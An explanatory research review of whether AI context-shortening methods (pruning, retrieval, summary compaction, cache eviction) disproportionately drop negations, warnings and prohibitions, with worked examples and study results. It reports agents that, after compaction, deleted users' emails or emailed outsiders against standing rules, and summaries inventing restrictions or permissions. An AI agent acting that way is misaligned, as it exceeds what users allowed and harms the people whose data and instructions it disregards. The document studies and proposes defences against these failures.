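# Whether AI systems that shorten text lose negations, caveats and safety instructions first

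## How AI systems choose what text to keep, and what would count as bias

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are often given more text than they can process, or more than anyone wants to pay to process. The software around the model therefore shortens the text. It may delete words from a prompt, pass on only a few of thousands of search results, replace a long conversation with a summary, or discard part of what the model has stored about earlier text. Most of these methods use a salience heuristic, a rule that scores pieces of text for importance so that the lowest-scoring ones can be removed.

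Critics worry that such rules are biased against negations, exceptions, safety warnings and standing instructions never to do something. These are usually short and rarely help with the current task, and they may appear only once, long before they matter. Testing whether they disappear first means comparing how often they are lost with how often other content is lost, because a system that discards most of a text would be expected to lose most of its warnings even without any bias.

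### Why systems shorten text

The most obvious reason to shorten text is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists windows of a million tokens for three Claude models and 200,000 for the company's smallest model. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a long task step by step, can fill much of that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average output of several hundred thousand tokens per run on two current agent tests.

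Memory is also scarce. For every token it reads, a model stores a key and a value, two lists of numbers that let it attend to that token later without reprocessing it. At a hundred thousand tokens, this store, called the KV cache, takes up more of the chip's memory than the model itself, according to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026).

Keeping all the text also costs money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or 20 cents per million for text already in the company's cache. An agent typically sends its whole history again at each step, so with a million-token history, rereading the cached text over 500 steps would alone cost $100.

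Longer input can also make the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, attributes part of the problem to repeated, outdated and irrelevant material diluting the important evidence.

Larger context windows have not ended summarization. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that developers no longer needed "lossy summarization". That was optimistic, since the company's guide to context windows still recommends summarizing as the main strategy for long conversations.

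### How systems choose

When a system shortens a text, nobody can know which parts a later question will depend on. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that every method therefore uses an easily computed proxy for importance, and that the methods differ largely in which proxy they use.

Prompt pruning deletes tokens, phrases or sentences before the main model processes the prompt. Classic pruners use a smaller language model to score each token by its self-information, meaning how surprising the token is given what came before. Perplexity, a related measure, averages surprise over a passage. The pruner deletes predictable tokens, on the theory that a reader could have guessed them. Some newer pruners instead use a classifier trained on examples of what a larger model kept.

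Ranking by similarity determines which passages the model sees. The system typically converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Passages that rank too low to be included remain in storage but don't affect the answer.

An extractive summary copies selected sentences, while an abstractive one consists of new sentences. Agents mostly rely on abstractive summaries, in a step called compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. What the summary keeps depends on what the model treats as important, guided by a prompt, rather than on a formula. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a testing tool that by default compacts when the context window is 90% full. Its standard prompt tells the model to include the task overview,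 the current state, important discoveries and next steps. Other prompts cover more, such as the one Salle and colleagues used, which explicitly told the model to include constraints that should persist.

Eviction permanently removes entries from the KV cache. Many eviction policies score each entry by attention, the weight the model gave it while processing other tokens, and discard the lowest-scoring entries. Others use only position and keep the first few tokens plus the most recent ones.

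Some systems shorten text without scoring its content. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears the oldest tool results first and leaves a placeholder. If an old result is a file containing a warning, the rule removes the whole file, including the warning, because of the result's age.

The methods also differ in whether their cuts can be undone. Ranking can bring a passage back for the next question, but an evicted entry or an omitted sentence is gone unless the system kept a copy elsewhere. Gou's survey describes the main risk of condensing many items into one as "loss of details and conditions", and conditions are a large part of what this report examines.

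### What counts as restrictive content

Restrictive content is an umbrella term for negations, caveats, exceptions, warnings and prohibitions. A firm's notes to an AI assistant might contain one of each:

- Negation: "The backup server is not encrypted."
- Caveat: "These sales figures are provisional."
- Exception: "Refund any order under $50, except gift cards."
- Warning: "Restarting the database during the day can corrupt open orders."
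- Prohibition: "Never email a customer without approval."

The categories overlap, and wording doesn't reliably show which one a statement belongs to. For example, "Change only these two files" forbids changing any other file without using a negative word. Salle and colleagues sensibly count such limits together with "don't touch X".

The research also often distinguishes prohibitions, which are instructions not to do something, from requirements, which are instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) calls them omission and commission constraints. Another category is the side constraint, a user's standing instruction about how a task may be done that could be removed without changing the task's goal. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term, in work that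 followed an agent's reported deletion of a user's emails in February 2026. One of its examples is a request to email Sarah, on the condition that the user sees every draft before it is sent. That condition is grammatically a requirement, but it restrains the agent as firmly as a prohibition would. Other side constraints express only a style preference, so not all of them are restrictive.

### Four ways for a restriction to fail

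Suppose the assistant emails a customer without approval, although a rule forbids it. Shortening the text may have deleted the rule, weakened it to "seek approval where practical", or reversed its meaning. The rule may also have been intact in a policy file that the search didn't retrieve. Or the rule may have been in the text given to the model, and the model failed to follow it.

Summaries seem to distort user constraints only rarely, judging by the one count available from real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints and had a model check each against the next summary, which contradicted only 3 of them. When a model breaks a rule, a stronger alternative to deletion is that the model ignored a rule it still had. In Gamage's experiments, the rules stayed in the context throughout, but some models still broke a prohibition in the same response in which they met a requirement.

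Two measurements help distinguish these failures. The retention rate is the share of instructions still present after shortening, and the violation rate is the share of trials in which the system does what an instruction forbade. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why both are needed. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, it deleted emails anyway in 30 of 100 sessions. When they restated the rule in the next message and kept the same summary, it still did so in 13. Losing the rule therefore explains much of the misbehaviour, but not all of it. Even in those 13 sessions, the agent may not have simply ignored the rule, because at least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

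A summary can also lose a rule without harm following. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, but in 47 of those 75 the agent deleted nothing. A low retention rate therefore shows that safeguards were lost, but not that harm followed.

### Preferential loss

An AI system shows bias, or preferential loss, if it drops restrictive content more often than other content of similar length, position and repetition. This can be measured by dividing the share of restrictive content lost by the share of matched other content lost. A ratio of 1 means the system loses both at the same rate, and a ratio above 1 means it loses restrictive content at a higher rate.

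Say a manual has 1,000 sentences, 50 of them warnings, and a system shortens it to 200 sentences. If the system drops 40 of the warnings and 760 of the other 950 sentences, it has dropped 80% of each. The ratio of the two loss rates is 1, so there is no bias.

Suppose the system now drops 48 of the 50 warnings but still keeps 200 sentences in all. It loses 96% of the warnings and 79% of the other sentences, a ratio of about 1.2. This ratio understates the difference because a heavy cut leaves it little room to rise. When 80% of the other content is lost, even losing every warning gives a ratio of only 1.25. The survival rates show the difference more clearly, with 4% of the warnings remaining against 21% of the other sentences. For severe cuts, it makes sense to look at survival as well as loss.

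When summaries cut little, the ratio of loss rates can instead exaggerate the difference. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions (what the agent should leave alone) and 6.2% of feature requirements (what it should build). Exclusions were therefore dropped at 5.9 times the rate of requirements, although 63% of them survived, compared with 94% of requirements.

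This evidence does not establish preferential loss. The researchers do not describe matching features and exclusions for length or position, and features have an advantage because a summary of what the agent has built will often restate the request for them. The result also depends on the comparison. The same summaries dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as an instruction to work in a certain order, and scope exclusions were lost at about the same rate (a ratio of about 1.0). The pattern is equally consistent with a bias against restrictions and a general neglect of anything about how to work.

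### Equal loss, unequal harm

A method with a ratio of 1 can still be unsafe. Deleting "old" from "The old valve is not safe to open under pressure" leaves the warning intact, but deleting "not" reverses it and could lead to an accident. A pruner that deleted one adjective in ten and one "not" in ten would be unbiased by this measure, yet the missing negations would cause nearly all the damage.

Dropping a whole sentence, such as the line about the valve, leaves the reader uninformed, which is usually better than misinformed. The result depends on what the system would have done without the instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested nine workplace rules on seven models. Compaction raised the rate of forbidden emails to outsiders by 62 percentage points. It did not raise disclosures of a customer's social security number, because the models tend to refuse that request with or without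 a rule.

The expected damage depends on both how often a type of content is lost and how much harm each loss does. Removing text evenly does not guarantee that the right text is kept. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, found one eviction policy that removed almost equal shares of two competing instructions but still performed badly, because it discarded the wrong tokens within each.

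### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test for bias first needs to match text by length, comparing a "not" with other single words and a ten-word warning with other ten-word sentences. A long passage has more chances to leave some trace in a summary, while a short one takes fewer words to copy in full, so comparing texts of different lengths could skew the result either way.

An instruction's position in the text can make a system look biased against what the instruction says. Most of the compactors that Wang and colleagues tested kept a side constraint better when it was near the end of the history, which puts standing rules at a disadvantage because they tend to come at the start. Chen, Geh and colleagues found that order also matters in cache eviction. They compressed prompts made up of a task and an instruction to keep the prompt secret. When the secrecy instruction came first, the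 models kept doing the task well but leaked the prompt. When the task came first, performance on it fell quickly. Testing only one order could have made this effect look like a bias against one type of instruction.

Restrictions are also at a disadvantage because they may be stated only once. A user's goal comes up again whenever the user or the agent discusses progress, but an instruction like "don't touch the login page" may never be repeated. In tests by Wang and colleagues, repeating a side constraint improved its retention, with little further gain beyond about 30 repetitions. A fair test for bias would therefore compare a rule stated once with a fact that was also stated only once.

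A fair comparison of warnings and facts also needs the same budget for both, meaning how much text the system may keep. In Chen's *Governance Decay* experiments, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% when the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15. If warnings were measured under a tight limit and facts under a loose one, almost any system would appear biased against warnings. Comparing warnings in long histories with facts in short ones would have the same effect. On one set of agent transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the input grew towards 100,000.

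Emphasis may hide a bias instead of creating one. People often word warnings more forcefully than ordinary facts, which could offset any tendency to drop warnings. With one compactor, putting "This is an important constraint" in front of an instruction raised its retention from 9% to 22%.

Studies that compare how often AI systems obey different types of instruction, rather than how often they retain them, need one more control because some instructions are harder to follow. Gamage included an easy prohibition (never use the word "however") and a hard requirement (put the incident number in every response), so that difficulty alone could not explain a gap between prohibitions and requirements.

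## Four views of why restrictions go missing

Researchers explain these failures in four ways. Some hold that AI systems drop restrictions because they seem unimportant to the task. Others think an instruction's position and repetition matter far more than what it says. Studies of search engines and long conversations suggest instead that the model handles the restriction badly even though it is still there. And some researchers and developers argue that the problem occurs only under certain conditions and is easy to prevent.

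The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Moving a rule to the end of a conversation helps if its position was the problem, but does little if the model fails to follow rules even when they are well placed.

### Restrictions look unimportant to the task

In *Governance Decay*, Chen argues most directly that restrictions go missing because developers give the summarizer the wrong goal. They build compaction to keep an agent working and judge it by whether the agent still completes its task, so compaction "treats standing policies as low-salience content". A summarizer can meet that standard and still drop a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company", because the rule is old, has nothing to do with the current step, and uses up words that could go to results and next steps.

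Salle and colleagues propose much the same explanation for coding agents, though only as a hypothesis. They write that constraints are "not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly". In one of their tests, an agent must rebuild a program without copying the original. To continue, it needs to know which parts it has finished and which still fail, but not that copying is forbidden. An agent that forgot this rule might even finish sooner.

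They also point out that the agent's code is saved on disk, where the agent can reread it, while the ban on copying exists only in the conversation. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so once a summary leaves out the ban, later summaries can't restore it. This explains why the loss is permanent better than why it happens. A summarizer that considered what the agent could recover elsewhere would keep the ban and leave out the code.

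The best evidence for this view is that agents' behaviour depends on what the summary contains. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it had dropped. This is strong evidence that deletion causes violations, but weaker evidence about why the summarizer deleted the rule, because a model writing a summary produces no importance scores to inspect. The rule's age could explain the deletion just as well as its apparent irrelevance could.

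Prompt pruners do produce scores, so the argument can be more exact for them. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) describes a pruner that uses a small language model to give each token a single score for its contribution to the result, then keeps the highest-scoring tokens. The paper's rationale is that articles, auxiliary verbs and similar words carry little meaning. In its example, "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" becomes "movie good liked much".

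They describe their ranking as "indifferent to illocutionary force", meaning that it takes no account of whether a sentence states, asks, warns or forbids. Because the ranking gives each token a single number, it has no principled way to treat "not" differently from another small grammatical word such as "the". They warn that the pruner may cut negations and safety-critical clauses, and advise against using it where safety depends on every constraint surviving.

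However, they did not measure how often this happens, and a system that doesn't account for whether a word is restrictive will not necessarily drop restrictive words more often than others. Demonstrating preferential loss requires evidence that restrictive words score lower than comparable ones.

### Position and repetition decide

Under the rival explanation, a system can lose restrictions without responding to meaning. For example, software that keeps only the last five turns of a conversation deletes everything earlier, whether it is a rule or a joke.

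Chen, Geh and colleagues argue that cache eviction often has a similar effect, even with more elaborate scoring. They call it eviction bias when a policy removes a larger share of one instruction's stored entries than of another's. A tendency to drop prohibitions can't explain why the damage shifted when they put the secrecy instruction after the task instead of before it.

However, the damage to each instruction also depended on the eviction policy and the model, so it did not simply switch from one instruction to the other. The same researchers found that policies often misidentify which tokens carry an instruction's meaning, which fits the idea that the importance scores themselves are at fault.

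Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why summaries lose restrictions. The request to summarize comes right after the conversation, so a constraint near the end is close to the request, and earlier work they cite found that models followed instructions better when the relevant statement was nearby. This differs from the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which models use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. If that pattern held for compaction, a rule at the start would be fairly likely to survive.

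They sorted constraints into five types, including those on actions, confidential information and answer format, and found none that compactors kept reliably. The best-kept type survived 36% of the time with the compactor that kept it best. They conclude that the loss is "a general property of current compaction methods" and not confined to one type of instruction. Repetition also seems to help outside the laboratory. In some real coding sessions, the agent restated a constraint while working, so the summarizer had a later copy to find.

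Position and repetition appear to matter more than wording, but wording has some effect. Constraints on how the agent should work fared worse than other types, and emphatic phrasing helped.

Some of Chen's own results fit this claim well. Of the compaction strategies in *Governance Decay*, the one that kept only recent turns produced the most violations. One that always kept the oldest turn preserved the rule, because the rule happened to be in that turn.

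In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a summarizer drops a standing rule because of its position or because it seems unimportant, since such a rule is usually old, unrepeated and irrelevant to the next step. An experimenter could put two sentences in the same early position, one a rule and the other a fact that the agent needs for its next step. If position determines what is lost, both should survive about equally often. If the summarizer favours whatever helps with the next step, the fact should survive more often. Even that result wouldn't show a bias against rules in particular, because the summarizer might drop an unneeded fact just as often. Restrictions would then be lost because they are so often unnecessary for the next step.

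### The words survive but the model mishandles them

A system can have the full text and still act as if the restriction weren't there. The two explanations so far cover only restrictions that disappear from the text.

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) show in *NevIR* how a restriction can go missing in search. One of their passages about nickel coins says that steel replaced nickel "except in the United States and Canada", while another says that it did so throughout both countries. Only the first can answer a question about where nickel coins stayed in use. Because the passages share nearly all their words, a common type of ranker converts them into almost identical lists of numbers. It then tends to put the same passage first, whichever one the question calls for. Most of the rankers tested, all from 2023 or earlier, did no better than chance.

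If the software passes on only the top passage, the model may never receive the exception, even though no one has deleted it.

One of their examples is harder to classify. A university web page listed things not to do when someone has a seizure, such as holding the person down, and Google Search displayed the list as if it were advice. Weller and colleagues attribute this to a failure to understand the negation, but for the reader it was a deletion, because the list appeared without its "do not".

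Gamage argues that prohibitions are inherently harder to sustain than requirements in long conversations. At the thirteenth turn of one test, the model Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every response but broke a ban on bullet points in 63% of them.

Gamage argues that the model's own earlier responses reinforce a requirement, because each one contains the incident number and serves as an example. To obey the prohibition, the model must override a habit every time it writes, and the original rule is the only instruction to do so. As the conversation grows, that rule competes with more text for the model's attention, which Gamage calls attention dilution.

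A simpler explanation is that examples earlier in the conversation account for the whole effect. Following a requirement gives the model something visible to copy, whereas avoiding bullet points does not. Gamage doubts that this is enough, because some models followed requirements unreliably early in the conversation, when they should already have had examples to copy. That objection is not very strong, since a pattern may need several correct responses before it takes hold. Breaking a prohibition also leaves an example, so one bulleted list may encourage the next. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The rules were also all about formatting, and one model, Gemma 4, almost never broke any of them, so the difficulty is not universal.

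Chen's agents mostly broke rules that were missing from their summaries, while Gamage's models broke rules that were still in the context. These seem to be two different failures, so both explanations could be right, although *Governance Decay* presents Gamage's result as the same phenomenon with a different proposed cause.

The stronger claim that language models cannot process "not" at all looks wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that a model's middle layers promote words that fit the negated description and, less often, suppress words related to the excluded answer. The model therefore represents the meaning of a phrase such as "not Europe". Gamage's argument is compatible with this finding, because a model can understand a ban on bullet points and still write them. The results in *NevIR* are also compatible with it, but they apply mainly to rankers that reduce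 a passage to a single list of numbers. Rankers that read the question and passage together did better.

### The effect is conditional and cheap to prevent

A more optimistic group thinks that alarming results often come from particular settings or crude measurements. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that they "do not claim that compression universally breaks alignment." They sent models harmful requests with and without cache compression. A filter that looked for stock refusal phrases detected far fewer refusals after compression, but a trained classifier and human readers found that the models were mostly still refusing, in different words. Even the drop measured by the filter disappeared when the context was short or when the researchers used another eviction policy.

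This is a good argument against trusting a single measure. It is weaker evidence about users' own rules, which safety training does not reinforce. The models in this study kept refusing even when the researchers removed the safety instructions altogether. The reassuring result did not hold on another standard set of harmful prompts, where the classifier also recorded fewer refusals after compression.

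Developers of compression methods tend to argue from task scores. Raiyan and colleagues report that cutting prompts by 20% preserves performance for most models. They also give a mathematical reason to expect light pruning to be safe. Suppose that deleting any one token does harm of at most C times its score, where C is a constant for the task. Suppose also that each pair of deletions adds at most a fixed amount, γ, of further harm. Then deleting q tokens does total harm of at most

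C × (the sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + γ × q(q − 1)/2.

Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens makes the first part as small as possible. The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of deletions, so heavy pruning eventually fails.

The reasoning is sound if a low score means little harm, but critics dispute that it does. If "not" receives a low score and deleting it reverses a warning, C has to be very large to cover the damage, which makes the guarantee useless. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check this assumption for the models they tested.

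The task scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. When the same researchers reversed their method and kept the lowest-scoring tokens, the models still classified most texts correctly after a light cut. Classification scores therefore can't show much about whether the pruner keeps the right words. Mathematical problems depend more on each word, and even a light cut with the same method substantially lowered scores on them.

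Salle and colleagues similarly found that scores for the two models with the largest context windows hardly changed when compaction came earlier, even though summaries were dropping rules against cheating. A score based only on whether a program works is the same whether the agent wrote the program or copied it.

The optimists have a stronger case when they argue that prevention takes little effort. Some software already includes an instruction to keep restrictions in its summarization prompt. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the standard prompt from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include. Such instructions are not always enough, since Salle and colleagues used a prompt with a similar one and still saw rules disappear.

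A more dependable approach is to preserve restrictions without relying on the summarizer to keep them. Chen's remedy copies each rule back word for word after every compaction, which adds a few dozen tokens. Wang and colleagues use a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages and store them separately. To prevent losses from caches, Chen, Geh and colleagues protect selected tokens from eviction, and Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at intervals.

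### Where the views part

Some researchers hold more than one of these views. Those who proposed the remedies also wrote the main arguments for the other explanations, and it is consistent to believe that a loss is serious by default and easy to prevent. Wang and colleagues, who supply much of the evidence on position, also say that compactors prioritize continuing the task.

Summaries sometimes add restrictions as well as lose them, which complicates all four explanations. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves and found that just under 2% stated a restriction that nobody had imposed. A smaller share stated permissions that the agent did not have. A tendency to discount restrictive content would not easily explain the invented restrictions.

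In an early set of tasks, Chu traced most invented restrictions to the agent's own earlier reasoning that an action needed approval. This suggests that summaries keep what the agent has been thinking about, whether or not it is true. But approvals were part of these tasks, so a summary meant only to help the agent continue might also have mentioned them.

The disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments can address:

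- **Do the scores rate restrictive wording low?** They should if restrictions disappear because they look unimportant. If position and repetition are what matter, the difference should largely vanish once those are equal. Researchers can check a pruner's scores directly, but for a written summary they have to infer importance from what survives.
- **Are prohibitions lost more than matched requirements?** Gamage's reasoning predicts that models will obey prohibitions less even when nothing has been deleted. It does not predict that summarizers will delete them more often.
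- **Is the failure deletion or disregard?** Restoring the missing rule, as Wang and colleagues did in their email test, helps to tell the two apart.
- **Does simple protection remove it?** The optimistic case depends on protection working outside the tests that introduced it, including when a rule is hard to identify or someone is trying to get it removed.

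## Does pruning by predictability delete the word "not"?

It can, because a pruner that scores words by predictability tends to delete "not" where it is easy to guess and keep it where it is surprising. Limited evidence suggests that trained pruners, which learn what to keep, retain "not" more often than most other small words. But a search found no counts of deleted negations for the best-known tools, and a pruner that keeps most negations can still break up many of the instructions that contain them.

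### Scoring words by surprise

*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pruner called Selective Context, which is based on the idea that language is redundant. For example, if someone asks whether you picked up the groceries and you answer "Yes, I did get the groceries", the words after "yes" add nothing.

Selective Context measures redundancy by self-information. The score of a token xₜ is

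I(xₜ) = −log₂ P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that a small language model gives the token after reading the ones before it. The score is in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10.

The software scores each sentence's tokens separately because Li and colleagues noticed that models tend to give later text lower scores. It then groups tokens into noun phrases and adds up the scores within each phrase. It ranks these phrases together with the remaining single words and deletes everything below a chosen percentile. In one example, deleting the lower-scoring half of the phrases and words left 57% of the tokens.

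Joining tokens into phrases makes "not" more likely to be deleted. Li and colleagues merge noun phrases but not verb phrases, so "not" is usually scored alone, while a phrase's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A three-token phrase averaging 3 bits per token scores 9 and ranks above a "not" that scores 5. This affects every unmerged word, not just negations. "No" should be deleted less often, because in a phrase like "no aspirin" it is kept or deleted with its noun.

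### When "not" is easy to guess

The example below gives a probability for each word in the warning "Do not give aspirin to children". The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Self-information |
|---|---|---|
| Do | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| not | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| give | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| aspirin | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| to | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| children | 1/4 | 2 bits |

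If the pruner deletes the two lowest-scoring words, "Do not give aspirin" remains. The ban is now too broad, which is the safer kind of error. Deleting one more word removes "not" and leaves "Do give aspirin".

Pruning can delete "not" much sooner in boilerplate. After "Past performance is", a model trained on many investment disclaimers might give "not" a probability of 15/16, which is a score of about 0.09 bits. Even light pruning could then remove the word, leaving "Past performance is a guide to future results".

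The cut-off is also a percentile, so it depends on the rest of the text. A "not" that scores 3 bits may be kept in a chatty email but deleted from a report full of names and figures, which raise the cut-off.

A more basic problem is that a word's score depends only on what comes before it. "Not" gets the same score in "Do not give aspirin to children" and "Do not hesitate to call", because in both it follows only "Do". The words that make the first "not" important come later, so they can't raise its score.

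### Separate budgets for instructions and examples

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, kept predictability as the score but gave different parts of the prompt separate budgets. They reasoned that the instruction and the question directly shape the answer, whereas worked examples often repeat one another. By default, the instruction keeps 85% of its tokens and the question 90%. The examples get what is left:

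share of examples kept = (τL − 0.85 × L_instruction − 0.9 × L_question) / L_examples

Here L is the length of the whole prompt in tokens, τ is the share of those tokens the developer wants to keep, and the other lengths are those of the three parts.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instruction, 100 of question and 1,800 of examples, and the developer wants to keep 20%, or 400 tokens. The instruction and question take 175 of these. That leaves 225 tokens for the examples, or 12.5% of their original length.

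LLMLingua next drops whole examples, keeping those with the highest perplexity up to a limit of twice the examples' allowance. Any unused room goes to the instruction and question. It then prunes individual tokens in segments of 100, scoring each segment based on the compressed text before it. Developers can also train the small scoring model on the larger model's outputs to make the two models' predictions more similar.

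In one compressed prompt about counting objects, the instruction was unchanged, but the list of objects in the example shrank to "a blackberry, a a ne a a a a".

For restrictions, these budgets probably matter more than the scoring. With the numbers above, a rule in the instruction faces a 15% cut. If a developer instead puts the rule in a long document and passes the document to LLMLingua as an example, the cut is almost 90%.

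Repeating a rule may also help less with LLMLingua than with summaries, where Wang and colleagues found that repetition improved retention. LLMLingua takes earlier segments into account when it scores later ones, so a second copy of a rule should be more predictable than the first and therefore more likely to be deleted.

LLMLingua can also delete parts of words. In one of its compressed prompts, "rearranged" became "reanged". If the scoring model splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the pruner could delete "un" and leave the ordinary word "safe".

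LLMLingua is best known for shortening a prompt 20-fold with little loss of accuracy. On a set of school maths problems, it cut the prompt from 2,366 tokens to 117, and accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. However, that prompt consisted largely of worked examples. The result shows that a model can learn from badly garbled examples, but it gives little reason to think that a list of prohibitions would keep its meaning after the same compression.

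Some evidence supports the idea that a reader can restore predictable words. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reconstruct all nine steps of a worked solution from a heavily compressed version, although the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled.

But a model fills gaps with what is likely, which may not be what the text said. When GPT-4 restored the list of objects, it added an apple, a pear and a peach that weren't in the original. A missing "not" is even harder to restore, because the sentence can look complete without it, as in "Past performance is a guide to future results." Unusual exceptions are at particular risk of being lost, because a reader who fills in the usual rule would leave them out.

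### Learning what to keep

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *LLMLingua-2* that predictability scores use only the preceding words and were not designed to measure what a shortened prompt needs. They replaced the scores with a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word and estimates the probability that the word should stay.

GPT-4 produced the classifier's training data by shortening about 5,200 transcripts of council meetings, in chunks of at most 512 tokens. Its prompt told it to remove only "unimportant words" and not to reorder, change or add any. Software then matched each shortened text to the original and labelled every original word as kept or dropped. After the worst matches were discarded, the classifier was trained to predict these labels. In use, it ranks all the words by their probability of being kept and retains as many of the top ones as the length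 limit allows, in their original order.

GPT-4's instructions did not mention negation, so whether LLMLingua-2 keeps "not" depends on which words GPT-4 kept when it shortened transcripts of council meetings. Those transcripts are not much like an agent's list of rules.

The LLMLingua-2 classifier keeps useful details better than predictability scoring. With about a third of each meeting transcript left, a model answered 86.9% of questions correctly, compared with 87.8% from the full text. It scored 67.5% with LLMLingua and 66.3% with Selective Context, though both kept slightly more text. The transcripts came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, so the comparison favours LLMLingua-2.

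One published example includes a restriction. A city council could adopt a proposed ordinance "without alteration" or submit it to the voters "without alteration". LLMLingua-2 cut the passage to about half its length, keeping the first "without alteration" and dropping the second. GPT-4 did not restore the second one when it reconstructed the passage, so the text no longer required the council to give voters the original wording.

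These methods all date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the LLMLingua tools. Kummer (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, benchmarked four versions of LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2, and *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses LLMLingua-2 as its compressor. Commercial products may well use something else.

Some researchers now prefer to have a language model rewrite the prompt. Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cmprsr*, call deletion the most popular approach when the software doesn't know the question in advance, but report that a rewriting model they trained does better. In their main comparison, LLMLingua-2 still preserved more answers than any of the off-the-shelf rewriting models when the shortened prompt was limited to 30% or 50% of the original length.

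### Why whole instructions rarely survive

A pruner can keep most words and still lose most instructions, because each instruction depends on several words. If an instruction needs k tokens and the pruner keeps each one independently with probability p, the whole instruction survives with probability pᵏ.

The aspirin warning needs at least four words: "not", "give", "aspirin" and "children". If each word is one token and is kept independently with probability p, the chance that all four survive is p⁴. The chance that only "not" is deleted, which reverses the warning, is (1 − p) × p³.

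| Share of tokens kept | Warning intact | Warning reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 4% |
| 85% | 52% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Even if the pruner keeps 85% of tokens, the rate LLMLingua allows for instructions, almost half of such warnings would lose something essential under this simple model. A rule that needs 12 tokens would survive intact only 14% of the time. If the pruner keeps less than half the text, a warning would be more likely to be reversed than to survive intact.

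Real pruners do not delete at random. If the needed words have different chances of surviving, the calculation multiplies those chances instead. If the pruner tends to keep or drop neighbouring words together, the whole instruction is more likely to survive, but never more likely than whichever of its words is most likely to be deleted. In the illustrative scores above, "not" was more likely to be deleted than "give" or "aspirin", so a reversal is more likely than the table suggests.

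Wang and colleagues found that almost no side constraints remained after LLMLingua-2 shortened agents' histories. This does not by itself show that LLMLingua-2 deletes constraints more readily than other text, because ordinary facts of the same length would be lost just as often.

### What the counts show

In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shortened large models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and trained smaller models on the shortened text. They compared how often pruners deleted words from three groups. One group was stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of" that text-processing software often discards.

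"Not" normally counts as a stopword, but Lyu and colleagues moved it into a group with other logic words, numbers and mathematical symbols. LLMLingua-2 deleted the three groups at these rates:

| Target for deletion | Logic words, numbers and symbols | Stopwords | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 29% | 2% |
| 30% | 15% | 54% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% | 68% | 25% |

At the 30% target, LLMLingua-2 deleted words in the logic group, which includes "not", at about 0.3 times the rate of stopwords but 1.4 times the rate of other words. Stopwords are probably the better comparison because, like "not", they are mostly short and common. Relative to stopwords, the pruner is biased towards keeping the logic group.

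Even so, the result may not hold for "not". If "not" made up one in twenty words in its group, LLMLingua-2 could have deleted every "not" and the group's average could still have been 15%. Also, the texts were solutions to problems, where numbers and symbols matter a lot and prohibitions are probably rare.

Lyu and colleagues also tested two scores based on a language model's probabilities, but these can't stand in for Selective Context. They describe the scores as favouring predictable words, the opposite of what Selective Context does, and the printed formulas don't match that description.

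The only direct count of "not" comes from a study of an older method. In *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning*, Jung and Kim (2023) trained a pruner by trial and error, rewarding it for shortening a prompt only if the model's response stayed very close to its response to the full prompt. They then counted what the pruner deleted from a large set of instructions.

The pruner removed "a" 98% of the time, "the" 84% and "do" 71%. The table lists 0.040 for "not" without a unit, but this appears to be a fraction, which would mean 4%. The pruner removed about a quarter of all tokens, so at 4% it deleted "not" less often than the average token, at roughly a sixth of the rate.

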